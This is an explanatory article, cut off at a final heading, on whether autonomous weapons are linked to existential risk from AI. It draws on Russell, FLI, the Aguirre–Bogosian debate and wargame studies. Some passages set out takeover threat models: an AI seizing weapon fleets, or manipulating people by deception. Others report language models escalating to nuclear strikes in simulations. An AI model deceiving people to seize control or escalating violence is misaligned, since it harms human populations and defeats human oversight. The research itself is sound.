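# Killer robots in the dispute between AI ethics and existential-risk researchers

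## How the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell linked weapons to wider AI risk

Autonomous weapons, which campaigners and newspapers usually call killer robots, select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Two of their best-known opponents are the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from technology, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Both also warn that people could lose control of advanced AI, and that this might cause human extinction. Researchers disagree about how closely the two warnings are related.

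### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Much of the argument uses the definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). Under this definition, an armed quadcopter (a small four-rotor drone) that searches for and kills people who match pre-set criteria is an autonomous weapon, but cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones whose human crews make every targeting decision are not. Russell (2022), in an article on what the campaign taught him, also excludes missile defence systems because, although they act on their own, they shoot at missiles rather than people.

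The word "autonomy" can mislead by suggesting a machine with a will. Russell compares the weapon to a chess program. Programmers write the program and start it, but the program picks the moves, in positions nobody has seen before and through calculations its makers cannot follow. An autonomous weapon needs only that much autonomy. It acts on images from its camera, which the operator could not have known at launch.

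So the definition sets no minimum level of intelligence, though some governments have preferred a definition that sets one. In the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Russell complained that Britain counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand a commander's "higher-level intent". Under that definition, Britain could renounce autonomous weapons while giving up only machines that may never exist.

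Some products already on sale appear to meet the 2015 definition of autonomous weapons. The Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu drone advertised face recognition and autonomous hits on human targets. When Russell raised this in Geneva in 2023, Turkey's ambassador denied that the Kargu had ever been autonomous, and Russell produced archived copies of the advertisements.

### Two camps that overlap

The AI ethics camp consists of scholars and campaigners concerned mainly with harm that existing AI does to people, such as discrimination, surveillance and wrongful targeting. They argue from harms that have already happened to identifiable people, often people with little power to object. The use of AI in war is one of their concerns. Jacobin magazine's editors introduced *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (September 2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, by complaining that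 AI weapons kill people now while the public debates doomsday.

The existential-risk camp consists of researchers, funders and campaigners who worry mainly that advanced AI could cause human extinction, or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. It includes much of the AI safety field, and effective altruism, a movement that ranks causes by how much good extra effort would do, has funded much of the work. Häggström (2024) sets out the basic argument in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. People can build machines far better than humans at whatever taking over the world requires, and may do so fairly soon. Unless the builders take great care over the machines' goals, those goals may conflict with human welfare. The result would be loss of control, meaning that people can no longer predict, correct or stop what AI systems do.

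Many people belong to both camps. Häggström, a mathematician who says his heart is on the safety side, thinks the camps differ mostly in emphasis and has tried to work in both fields. Russell told the Lords committee that people are right to worry about the misuse of AI in the marketplace, jobs and control over civilisation. Autonomous weapons are hard to assign to either camp because they are a present danger to individuals and, if Russell is right about their numbers, a future danger to whole populations.

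### The two open letters of 2015

FLI first brought the camps together without mentioning weapons. After a conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015, it published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter in support of research on making AI do "what we want" it to do. The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability) or "extinction", which made it easy to sign. Over 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had both argued that superintelligence could destroy humanity, signed. So did Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, two AI researchers who have publicly doubted that claim. By September 2026, FLI's count had reached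 11,251.

Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition against autonomous weapons, reported that within days Elon Musk gave $10 million for FLI to administer as research grants in the spirit of the letter.

The weapons letter came six months later. Russell had the idea for it, according to GBH (2015), and on 28 July 2015 he and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories reasoned roughly as follows:

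1. Militaries will be able to deploy autonomous weapons within years, not decades.
2. If any major military power pushes ahead, a global arms race is almost certain to follow.
3. The weapons need no rare or expensive materials, unlike nuclear bombs, so every significant military will be able to mass-produce them. They will become the Kalashnikovs of the future.
4. Mass-produced weapons reach the black market, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords. These particular weapons suit assassination, repression and the killing of a chosen ethnic group.
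5. States should therefore prevent the race with a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

Campaigners want any use of force to be under meaningful human control, which means that a person understands the attack, decides on it and is accountable for it.

The signatories also argued that most AI researchers do not want to build weapons, and do not want others to provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of AI. Somebody could accept this argument while doubting every step of the one about arms races. It appeals partly to researchers' self-interest, which may help explain why so many signed. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of FLI, reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 others had signed by 29 July. By 2022, Russell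 put the figures at 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others. The letter's page showed 34,378 signatures in total in May 2026.

None of the five steps requires a machine smarter than those of 2015, so the argument would be no weaker if superintelligence turned out to be impossible. Its weakest step is probably the second, which the signatories asserted without defending. Eight years later, Russell told the Lords committee that most AI researchers were surprised by how slowly the weapons had arrived. He attributed the delay to military caution about the laws of war and to talented engineers refusing to do the work. This counts against an automatic race, but it weakens steps three and four much less, because they depend on cost and could still happen later.

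### What Russell links and what he keeps apart

Russell came to the subject when Human Rights Watch wrote to him in February 2013 about a campaign against killer robots and raised the possibility of a robot shooting a child who was holding a toy gun. He now considers that emphasis on accidents a strategic mistake, because people can reply that better software will make fewer errors.

Russell's own objection is that if no weapon needs its own operator, one person can launch as many as they can afford. Computer scientists call this scalability. Russell imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, and a million of them in one shipping container. He admits that the scenario is speculative. The endpoint would be a cheap weapon of mass destruction whose owner could pick victims by age, sex or ethnicity and leave the buildings standing. Greater accuracy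 would only make such selective killing easier.

Russell's argument about control starts with how machines are designed rather than with weapons. He set it out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, from which the magazine IEEE Spectrum drew the article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He gave a short version in an interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), a New York ethics institute. In his account, engineers build machines that are good at achieving objectives, then supply an objective. The flaw is that the objective may be badly stated, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for and starved. A badly stated objective does little harm in a weak machine, but a very capable one may pursue it by means that its designers never considered. Russell argues that nobody has a plausible account of how people would keep control of such a machine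 indefinitely.

Chess programs appear in both arguments. In the weapons argument, a chess program already has all the autonomy a killing machine needs. In the control argument, chess programs are harmless because they are not intelligent enough to consider bribing the referee. Loss of control therefore becomes dangerous when AI stops being narrow, but the weapons are dangerous before then.

The Carnegie interviewer asked whether autonomous weapons were Russell's biggest worry about the destruction of the world. He answered that, as far as possible, he would like to keep them "as a separate concern". He said the weapons do not have to be very smart, and nobody has much reason to give them the mental capacity to take over the world, because people want weapons that follow orders. His worry was that people would make billions of them and use them. *Human Compatible* makes the same division.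 According to a review in The Next Web, the book includes autonomous weapons among present-day threats, which it discusses before future ones.

Russell also argues that the weapons don't need hostile intentions to be dangerous. He says a conscious, malicious Skynet, the software that runs the robots in the *Terminator* films, "has never been a real problem." Breaking Defense interviewed him for *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), which summarizes his position as a fear of robots that obey the wrong human.

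He does accept some links, one of which is physical. If huge fleets of autonomous weapons existed, an AI system without a body could find it convenient to seize them. This link is fairly weak. Seizing the weapons would make a loss of control worse but would not cause it, because the system must already be very capable and beyond correction. The system also might not need the weapons, because an AI without robots could, as Häggström points out, work through people by deception and persuasion.

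Russell also saw a political link between weapons and wider AI risk. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), the host asked whether autonomous weapons offered a chance to set norms for AI in general. Russell replied that governments should stop seeing AI as a race for global dominance. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, would create so much wealth and be so easy to copy that monopolising it would be pointless. He thought "drawing a line in the sand" on physical weapons would help governments towards that view. This is compatible with what he said in 2020, because an agreement on one danger can make an agreement on another easier even if the two have separate causes.

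Russell's statements in 2026 treat loss of control and weapons as separate dangers. In June he warned that humanity was losing control of AI, according to the German report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026). In November he warned that people might use freely downloadable models to create biological weapons, in an interview summarised in Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). This argument resembles his case against drones, since both concern cheap means of mass killing that spread. In both cases he proposes controlling hardware. He told the Lords that nobody could contain targeting software, so a treaty should govern the physical drones. For downloadable models he proposes a security lock built into chips.

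Russell's second Reith Lecture for the BBC, in 2021, brought the weapons argument to a general audience. In *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, Scott objects that the talk was billed as covering the future of AI in warfare but dealt almost entirely with autonomous weapons, although armies are more likely to use AI to manage supplies and process battlefield information. Scott goes too far in saying that Russell wants all research in the field to stop, since Russell explicitly accepts some military uses, such as better warning of surprise attacks. But the criticism of the lecture's narrow focus is useful, because software that recommends targets to a human officer can affect who dies even though it falls outside the 2015 definition.

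### Slaughterbots

By 2017 Russell had decided that presentations and letters were not enough. Newspapers kept illustrating the subject with Terminators, which led readers to think the weapons were science fiction and the danger was a machine that hated people. With FLI's money and a team of film-makers, he made *Slaughterbots*, a short film that illustrated the scalability argument and had no rebelling machines. In one storyline, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny quadcopter to an audience and explains how it could carry out selective mass attacks. In the other, unidentified attackers use such drones on targets that include the US Congress and university students in several countries.

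The film premiered in Geneva in November 2017, at a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. It drew millions of views, and the press began to use stills from it in place of Terminator images. Many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the film's sales pitch was real. Russia's ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction.

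Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, used the same words for a better reason. In an op-ed excerpted by the think tank CNAS (2017), he wrote that slick production hid the film's "leaps of logic". He told Breaking Defense in 2019 that jamming, microwaves, nets and bullets all work against small drones, and that a growing threat would draw more investment in defences. Russell replied in the same article that working prototypes already exist and only mass production is missing, so a ban should target factories. That doesn't really answer Scharre, who doubts whether a swarm would get past such defences. The film vividly illustrates Russell's premise but is not evidence for it.

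### FLI's position and the three links

FLI tied autonomous weapons to wider AI risk more closely than Russell did. In *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, Jones (2020) called the weapons a "nascent catastrophic risk" in their own right because, as Russell had argued, they are cheap and can be used at scale. Jones added that automated forces could escalate a conflict faster than people could intervene. On AI governance, Jones argued that societies that let an algorithm decide to kill will struggle to insist on human responsibility in courts or hospitals. Jones also argued that if states cannot avoid an arms race in these weapons, it is "nearly impossible to see" how they would avoid a reckless race towards AGI.

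The point about courts and hospitals could have come from the AI ethics camp, but the point about AGI belongs to the existential-risk camp. It is a strong claim, because it implies that restraint over AGI is very unlikely without restraint over weapons, though a weapons treaty would not guarantee it. FLI still wants a binding treaty. Its *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that it cosponsored a forum in New York where ministers called for negotiations. After the Geneva talks in November, FLI declared in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that "we must take the issue elsewhere".

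These arguments mix three separate claims. One is that the dangers are causally linked, either because rivalry between states rewards speed and would produce both uncontrolled weapons and uncontrolled AGI, or because the weapons themselves would make a catastrophe more likely. Russell wants to keep the concerns separate, which is a reason to be careful with that claim, though he does not deny that such races are dangerous.

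Another claim is that the dangers share a remedy. According to this precedent argument, agreeing limits on autonomous weapons would make it easier to agree limits on AGI. The argument could hold even if the dangers had no causes in common, because it depends on what diplomats and governments learn from one agreement and can reuse in the next.

The last claim is that the same researchers, voters and states can support both causes without either losing out. FLI relied on something like this in its 2015 letters, and the signatures suggest that it held among AI researchers at the time. Some AI ethics scholars now deny it, and say that talk of extinction distracts from the people military AI already harms.

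## Whether military AI races make catastrophe or loss of control more likely

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" in its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, saying they could raise the risk of great-power war, nuclear war and accidents with AGI. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, similarly conclude that autonomous weapons pose an indirect existential risk at most. They call an extinction risk direct only if it can reach everyone, as a deadly enough burst of gamma rays would.

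Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI, argued for several indirect routes in 2020. His most persistent critic was Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit and had argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2017 that the movement should not campaign against the weapons. (He disclosed at the time that he was starting a research proposal for the US Army's research office.)

### Mass killing by cheap drones

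Aguirre put a price on the danger Russell had described, in which one person launches as many drones as they can afford. He estimated the cost of small armed drones like those in *Slaughterbots* as follows:

1. In mass production, a drone made of smartphone-type parts and a small charge costs $100.
2. Half the drones kill somebody, so each death costs $200.
3. Delivery doubles the price to $400 a death.
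4. Killing 100,000 people therefore takes 200,000 drones and $40 million.

Aguirre estimated that a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on downtown San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people. A nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, so the drones would cost about as much per person killed. They would also cost far less to develop.

The result is only as reliable as the guesses in the first two steps. If a drone costs $1,000 and one in ten kills somebody, each death costs $20,000 and the same attack costs $2 billion. Many governments could still afford that, but hardly any terrorist groups could.

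Bogosian replied that the estimate did not account for how such an attack would unfold. He put the range of a $100 drone at around 100 metres. Consumer drones with a range of one to eight kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars, and a killing drone must also carry explosives and a computer. At about 20 kilometres an hour, drones leaving a single container would need half an hour to cover a radius of ten kilometres. By then the explosions and the news on people's phones would have warned the city. Most people are in a building or vehicle at any given moment and would only have to stay there until the batteries ran out. An attacker could release drones from many places at once, but the timing and logistics would be much harder. Bogosian also thought that building hundreds of thousands of killing machines was too large an industrial project for any non-state group.

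Aguirre answered that this was speculation too. He said it depended on the drones improving slowly while cities put defences around every soft target, and that even then the countermeasures and fear would be a heavy burden on people. He largely conceded the point about terrorists, agreeing that for attacks with more than 1,000 casualties the greater risk comes from smaller states that make or buy the weapons. But he added that states sell weapons and lose track of them.

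Bogosian's figures count strongly against a cheap surprise attack on a whole city, because $100 doesn't buy a drone that flies ten kilometres, and one that flies only 100 metres couldn't carry out such an attack. They count much less against the possibility that a government already in control of the streets could use drones to kill part of its own population. It could release them block by block for weeks, longer than people can stay indoors. The saving in manpower would matter most here. In the discussion under Bogosian's 2017 post, one commenter noted that a bullet can already kill someone for a quarter, and another replied that the main cost of shooting people is labour.

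Neither case comes close to extinction. At $400 a death, killing everyone alive would take more than 16 billion drones and over $3 trillion, and the attacks would have to go uninterrupted. Cheap drones could threaten humanity as a whole only by setting off something larger.

### Escalation to nuclear war

Supporters of autonomous weapons say that sending machines to fight would save soldiers' lives. Aguirre answered by comparing expected deaths, which means deaths multiplied by their probability. Suppose a war would kill N human soldiers, and has a chance Pn of leading to a nuclear war that kills M people. Expected deaths are N + Pn × M. If machines replace the soldiers, N disappears, but the chance of nuclear war changes to Py, so expected deaths are Py × M. The machines are worse when:

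Py − Pn > N / M

With N at 50,000 and M at 4 billion, N / M is 1 in 80,000. So if autonomous weapons raised the chance of nuclear war by even a few thousandths of a percentage point, they would lead to more deaths than they prevented. Aguirre wrote the difference in deaths as (Py − Pn)(M − N), but it should be (Py − Pn)M − N. In his version, any increase in the chance of nuclear war means more deaths overall. In the correct version, the increase has to exceed N / M, but that threshold is so low that his conclusion still holds.

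Bogosian gave a larger estimate of the lives saved. Wars involving states kill about 87,000 people a year, and if automation cut that by a quarter, it would save some 650,000 lives over three decades. He preferred middle values of roughly a 10% chance of nuclear war over that period and 4 billion deaths if it happened. With those values, the expected deaths would cancel out the lives saved if the weapons raised the chance of nuclear war from 10% to 10.02%. He accepted that the effect on nuclear war mattered much more than some of the direct effects.

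The argument therefore depends on whether Py is larger than Pn. If it is smaller, the billions of potential deaths count in favour of the machines. Aguirre thought it was larger because leaders risk less when they send machines, victims would find it harder to tell who had attacked them, and machines built to fight other machines would leave little chance to calm things down. Bogosian argued that clashes between machines should be easier to settle, since a country can accept compensation for lost machines but not for dead soldiers. He also doubted that governments would start many more wars, because good machines are expensive to lose. Assuming that civilians make up half of war deaths, he calculated that robots would increase total casualties only if the difference, to governments, between losing an army of people and losing a comparable army of machines exceeded a third of the war's total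 cost.

There is some evidence that countries retaliate less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether the crew made the difference. In his wargames, national security professionals planned a response to a rival shooting down an American aircraft, and he randomly varied whether anyone was on board. The results supported his prediction that people retaliate with more restraint after losing a drone, and he checked the finding with a survey experiment on military officers.

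But the same research also points to an opposite effect. In the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg says that states are more willing to use drones in disputes. The overall risk depends on both the number of incidents and the chance that each one escalates, so if drones doubled the first and halved the second, the risk would stay the same.

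His drones also had remote human pilots, which limits what the experiment can show about autonomous weapons. It measured how people react to losing a machine, not what happens when a weapon fires without a human decision. A wargame described by RAND, an American research organisation, is more relevant. In it, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers also expected machines to be worse than people at interpreting rivals' signals, especially signals that a rival wants to de-escalate.

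The concern extends from clashes between machines to nuclear war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a nuclear balance as stable when nobody feels pressure to strike first. That depends largely on second-strike forces, the weapons a country expects to have left after an attack. Vold and Harris report the worry that AI surveillance could find hidden missile submarines. A state that believed, even wrongly, that its submarines could be found might feel it had to use its weapons before losing them. Early-warning software is another danger, because developers have no large record of real nuclear attacks and must train it on simulated ones. Officers may also trust it too much. In 1983 the Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it had malfunctioned.

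Horowitz does not think AI must make things worse. The risks might make leaders more cautious, and states that are confident in their second-strike forces have less reason to risk using unproven software. He says there isn't yet enough evidence for an empirical assessment, so any number for Py is a guess. Much of this danger comes from surveillance and warning systems, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover.

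### Language models in simulated crises

Real crises provide little evidence, so researchers have simulated crises and let language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make the decisions. These experiments test software that might one day advise a commander, not the software inside a drone.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight countries, all run by the same model, choosing among 27 kinds of action over 14 simulated days. They ran the simulation ten times for each combination of five models and three starting situations. All five models escalated early on, even when no attack had taken place, and tended to build up their militaries. Nuclear actions made up no more than 0.21% of all actions for the four models with safety training, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none. For a version of GPT-4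 without that training, the figure was about 7%. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

That study had no human players. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models play the same game, in which an American AI weapon misfires near Taiwan and kills members of a Chinese maritime militia. Depending on the model, the AI chose between 9 and 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The two newer models were more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon for targeting, but all three models were also more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. Telling the models that the players were all pacifists, or all "aggressive sociopaths", made no significant difference, which is a reason to doubt that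 they can stand in for people.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated crises between two nuclear powers, with both sides moving at once and choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, though in two of them a rule that simulated accidents had turned a lesser choice into the maximum. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

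Six months later, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far more restraint. They tested eight models on many variants of 151 scenarios, ran each variant five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, though the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

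These results conflict less than they seem to. Payne's 95% is a share of games, which averaged about 31 choices each, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. At the highest rate of nuclear use they found, 1.9%, a game of 31 independent choices would include nuclear use about 45% of the time. The rest of the gap probably comes from the experiments' design, since Payne's models could win or lose, often by a deadline, against an opponent that retaliated. Both experiments included GPT-5.2, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap.

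Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. Given the same escalation prompt five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sound strategy, but it is impossible to tell how much without human answers for comparison.

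A simulated crisis can show that a model's restraint depends on a deadline or on which country it is advising, which is useful to know before anyone asks the model for advice, but it can't provide a value for Py. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of those decisions. In a real crisis, officials might ignore the model's advice or trust it too much, and none of the four experiments measured which they would do.

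### Losing control of a battle and losing control of AI

Aguirre saw autonomous weapons as an early case of the problem of controlling AI in general. The argument from military rivalry to loss of control runs roughly as follows:

1. States that fear falling behind test their systems less.
2. A weapon that fights other machines must be unpredictable to the enemy, which makes it less predictable to its owner.
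3. Each side gains by reacting faster, until the machines act too quickly for people to intervene.
4. People then lose control of the machines.

Vold and Harris support the claim about testing with Nick Bostrom's work on races to build advanced AI. Some safety controls may only be possible late in development, so a team has to pause to add them, and in a close race it loses its lead. Other controls make the system slower or less capable. A team that is far ahead can add both kinds and stay ahead. Weapons differ in that armies have their own reasons to want equipment that does what they expect. Horowitz, like Russell, notes that militaries are often cautious about new capabilities.

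Aguirre's claim about unpredictability is more original, but it doesn't hold for every weapon and works best for those that improvise. A commander can know a plan that the enemy doesn't, so a weapon that follows the plan can surprise the enemy without surprising the commander. If an improvising weapon followed simple rules, its owner could foresee what it would do, but the enemy could also learn the rules and exploit them.

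Evidence about speed comes from current practice as well as from RAND's wargame. According to the Center for AI Safety's early 2026 newsletter *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*, the Pentagon's Project Maven combines satellite and drone surveillance, radar and social media, and recommends actions. The military can use it to choose a target, plan an attack and carry it out in one piece of software. Twenty people can now do targeting work that used to take 2,000, a figure the newsletter credits to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If the number of targets stays the same, each person handles a hundred times as many. As long as a person approves each strike, Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the 2015 definition, but that person has much less time to notice a mistake.

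The Center for AI Safety also says that fully autonomous AI weapons are not in use, but it describes autonomous drone warfare as highly prevalent in Ukraine. Both claims can be true only if people still make some of the decisions for those drones. It says that Anthropic refused to let its model, which Maven uses, be used in autonomous attacks because the model was not yet reliable enough, and that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and eventually signed one with OpenAI. If that is right, it is a small example of rivalry working against caution, since a supplier that wanted more reliability lost the contract to a competitor.

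Even if every step of the argument holds, it leads to a battle that nobody can stop, which is very different from a takeover by a misaligned AGI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human welfare. A takeover needs a system that can plan across many fields and resist correction. The machines in a runaway battle need no general intelligence or plan, and they stop when they run out of fuel, ammunition or targets. Such a battle could threaten humanity mainly by leading to nuclear war, the route already discussed. Vold and Harris discuss a scenario from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in which killer drones somehow escape their controllers and destroy humanity. They argue that "somehow" must mean hacking, a malfunction, or a system that improves itself and develops hostile goals. The last of these is the ordinary problem of controlling advanced AI, and the drones add little to it.

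A military race could still make AGI more dangerous by hurrying its development. Bogosian thought this effect would be small, because AGI would have so many civilian uses that companies and countries would compete for it anyway, and because the best research in 2017 came from universities and technology firms rather than armies. Maven's reliance on a company's model suggests he was right about where the leading work happens. But that reliance also means military demands now reach the companies that build the most capable AI, so pressure to relax safeguards on weapons could affect their other work.

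Like Häggström, Bogosian doubted that a hostile AI would need existing weapons. A superintelligence could hack computers, use biotechnology or build its own robots, so removing autonomous weapons would not make anyone safe. This is convincing for a system far beyond human ability, but less so for one that is only somewhat more capable than people and can't yet build an army, because taking over a large fleet of networked weapons would let it skip the most difficult step.

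He expected such a fleet to be hard to seize, since machines good enough to replace soldiers would be as suspicious of strange or unlawful orders as soldiers are. Aguirre saw a dilemma: commanders may be unable to correct a weapon that can refuse orders, even when it is wrong, but a weapon that can't refuse will carry out a massacre that human soldiers might have refused.

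## Whether existential-risk researchers should work on autonomous weapons

Working on autonomous weapons could be a poor use of an existential-risk researcher's time even if the weapons could make catastrophe more likely, since that time could go to AGI itself or to pandemics. Bogosian argued in 2017 that effective altruists should stay out of the campaign against autonomous weapons. Aguirre argued the opposite in 2020, before he had read Bogosian's post, and the two then debated the question in the comments.

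### The case for leaving the weapons alone

Bogosian first dealt with the objection that killing by machine is wrong in itself, because a machine cannot deliberate about a death or be held responsible for it. He replied with an example from his time in the artillery. An observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for the risk to civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew fires. Nobody in that chain deliberates about whether the killing is moral. If innocent people die, the blame often falls on a commander who set up bad procedures, and Bogosian thought it could fall on a weapon's engineers in the same way. He is probably right that armies already divide responsibility among many people. But everyone in an artillery chain takes part in the particular attack and can question it, which an engineer who finished the software years earlier can't do.

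The rest of his case was about consequences. He expected civilian industry to drive AGI, so he thought a ban on the weapons would do little for AI safety. He also thought a ban would probably fail. The research on arms control is "mixed to say the least", he wrote, and agreements seem to work only when the weapons are not vital to national security. If that were always true, campaigners could not persuade states to give up any weapon important enough to start an arms race. But the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles, which both considered vital. Each could count the other's missiles, though, and counting software is much harder.

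Bogosian wanted safety researchers to work with armies instead. Military equipment is generally more robust than civilian equipment, and he expected ethics panels and international watchdogs to examine lethal machines more strictly than any others. Standards developed there could then spread to the rest of AI. But when a commenter worried that military rivalry would stop states from sharing information, Bogosian replied that armies would of course keep their AI secret, and that this would not make other AI less safe, just as secret warship designs don't make cruise liners less safe. That secrecy would make it harder for standards to spread, because civilian developers can't learn much from the testing of secret systems. The comparison with ships is also outdated, since the Pentagon now uses models from the companies that supply everyone else. Its dispute with Anthropic suggests that a military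 customer may want less caution than its supplier does.

### How advisers and funders rank the issue

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do the most good with their careers, ranks world problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how solvable they are. Loss of control, extreme concentration of power and engineered pandemics lead its list, and autonomous weapons have no entry of their own. According to its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), nuclear weapons now come under great power conflict, and autonomous weapons would fit there too. In its career advice on AI safety in national security, however, 80,000 Hours gives autonomous weapons as an example of the most consequential and potentially most dangerous uses of AI.

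Coefficient Giving, a major funder of existential-risk work, made at least two small grants in this area under its former name, Open Philanthropy. In October 2020 it recommended $116,744 for Paul Scharre's work on AI and security at CNAS. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* lists a second grant, of $101,187 in September 2021, for a group of experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to look for confidence-building measures, or steps states take to prevent miscalculation and conflict. The funder counted both grants as work on risks from advanced AI, and neither funded a campaign for a ban.

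Founders Pledge was more enthusiastic about the issue and found the risks of AI-enabled warfare under-studied and under-funded. The largest organisations concentrate on humanitarian harm, and the few people who study how autonomy affects nuclear stability or great-power war receive even less money. But Founders Pledge was not enthusiastic about a ban, concluding that a treaty is not the most tractable solution. It advises donors to fund research on these strategic risks and to support confidence-building measures, starting with the states most likely to build the weapons, possibly through bilateral talks.

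This advice largely avoids Bogosian's objection, because states can agree to warn each other about tests or set up a hotline without giving up a weapon they value. It also drops much of what Aguirre hoped for, which was an example of military powers accepting a real limit on AI.

### The precedent argument

Aguirre's argument that a weapons treaty would help with AGI has three premises:

1. Autonomous weapons and AGI pose similar problems. Both invite races, secrecy and government involvement, and in both cases people may be unable to predict or stop what the machines do.
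2. The weapons are the easier problem to agree on.
3. The experience, institutions and habits of cooperation that an agreement requires would carry over to AGI.

He concluded that people worried about AGI have a reason to work on the weapons even if the weapons themselves are a smaller danger.

In his own list of similarities, Aguirre was less confident about government involvement than about races. He called government involvement "inevitable" for weapons but only "likely" for AGI, and military involvement in AGI only "possible". One commenter saw a more than 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science, engineering or commercial services, and doubted that treaties about warfare were the right tool for that. Aguirre agreed that if companies built AGI and governments stayed in the background, the weapons work would be less relevant, and civilian bodies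 such as the OECD would matter more. He wanted to prepare for both possibilities. Civilian bodies usually leave out military questions to make agreement easier, so they would have little experience with the rivalries that would drive the worst kind of AGI race. That is a good answer, but it means the first premise holds mainly for a race between states.

On the second premise, Aguirre called the weapons "the easiest possible opportunity for a 'win' in coordination amongst military powers". When leading AI researchers voted on a set of principles drawn up at Asilomar in California, the principle against an arms race in these weapons got the most support. In a European poll commissioned by the campaign against the weapons, 73% of respondents supported a treaty. Few if any manufacturers were yet making money from the weapons a treaty might ban.

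Bogosian replied that defence companies could still become a powerful lobby. He accepted that AI weapons looked like a fairly easy subject for military powers in 2020, but said "that will change in proportion to their battlefield utility". He expected agreements on civilian AI or supercomputing to be easier. Aguirre answered that hardly anybody cares about some of those subjects, and that the point was to show that states can agree on something that matters to armies.

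The second and third premises are in tension here. Weapons that are less useful to armies are easier to ban, but banning them teaches less about how to restrict AGI, which every major power may want badly. Aguirre proposed starting with weapons that are easy to abuse but offer "relatively little real military advantage to major powers", such as the small drones in *Slaughterbots*. Such a ban might be worth having for its own sake, but it would give no practice in the hardest part of restricting AGI, which is getting major powers to accept limits on something they want.

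Commenters also worried that a bad treaty would do harm. One thought that requiring a human in the loop would achieve little, because an official could press "confirm" every time without understanding the decision. This commenter expected companies that had to follow such a costly and pointless rule to resist later rules on AGI. Another thought FLI was calling for regulation without saying where it should stop, and could lose the trust it would need to ask for rules on AGI later. Aguirre doubted that goodwill towards international agreements runs out, and expected each agreement to make the next one easier. Neither side had much evidence beyond general impressions of regulation. Both effects seem plausible, and which is larger probably depends on whether the treaty works.

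### Landmines or biological weapons

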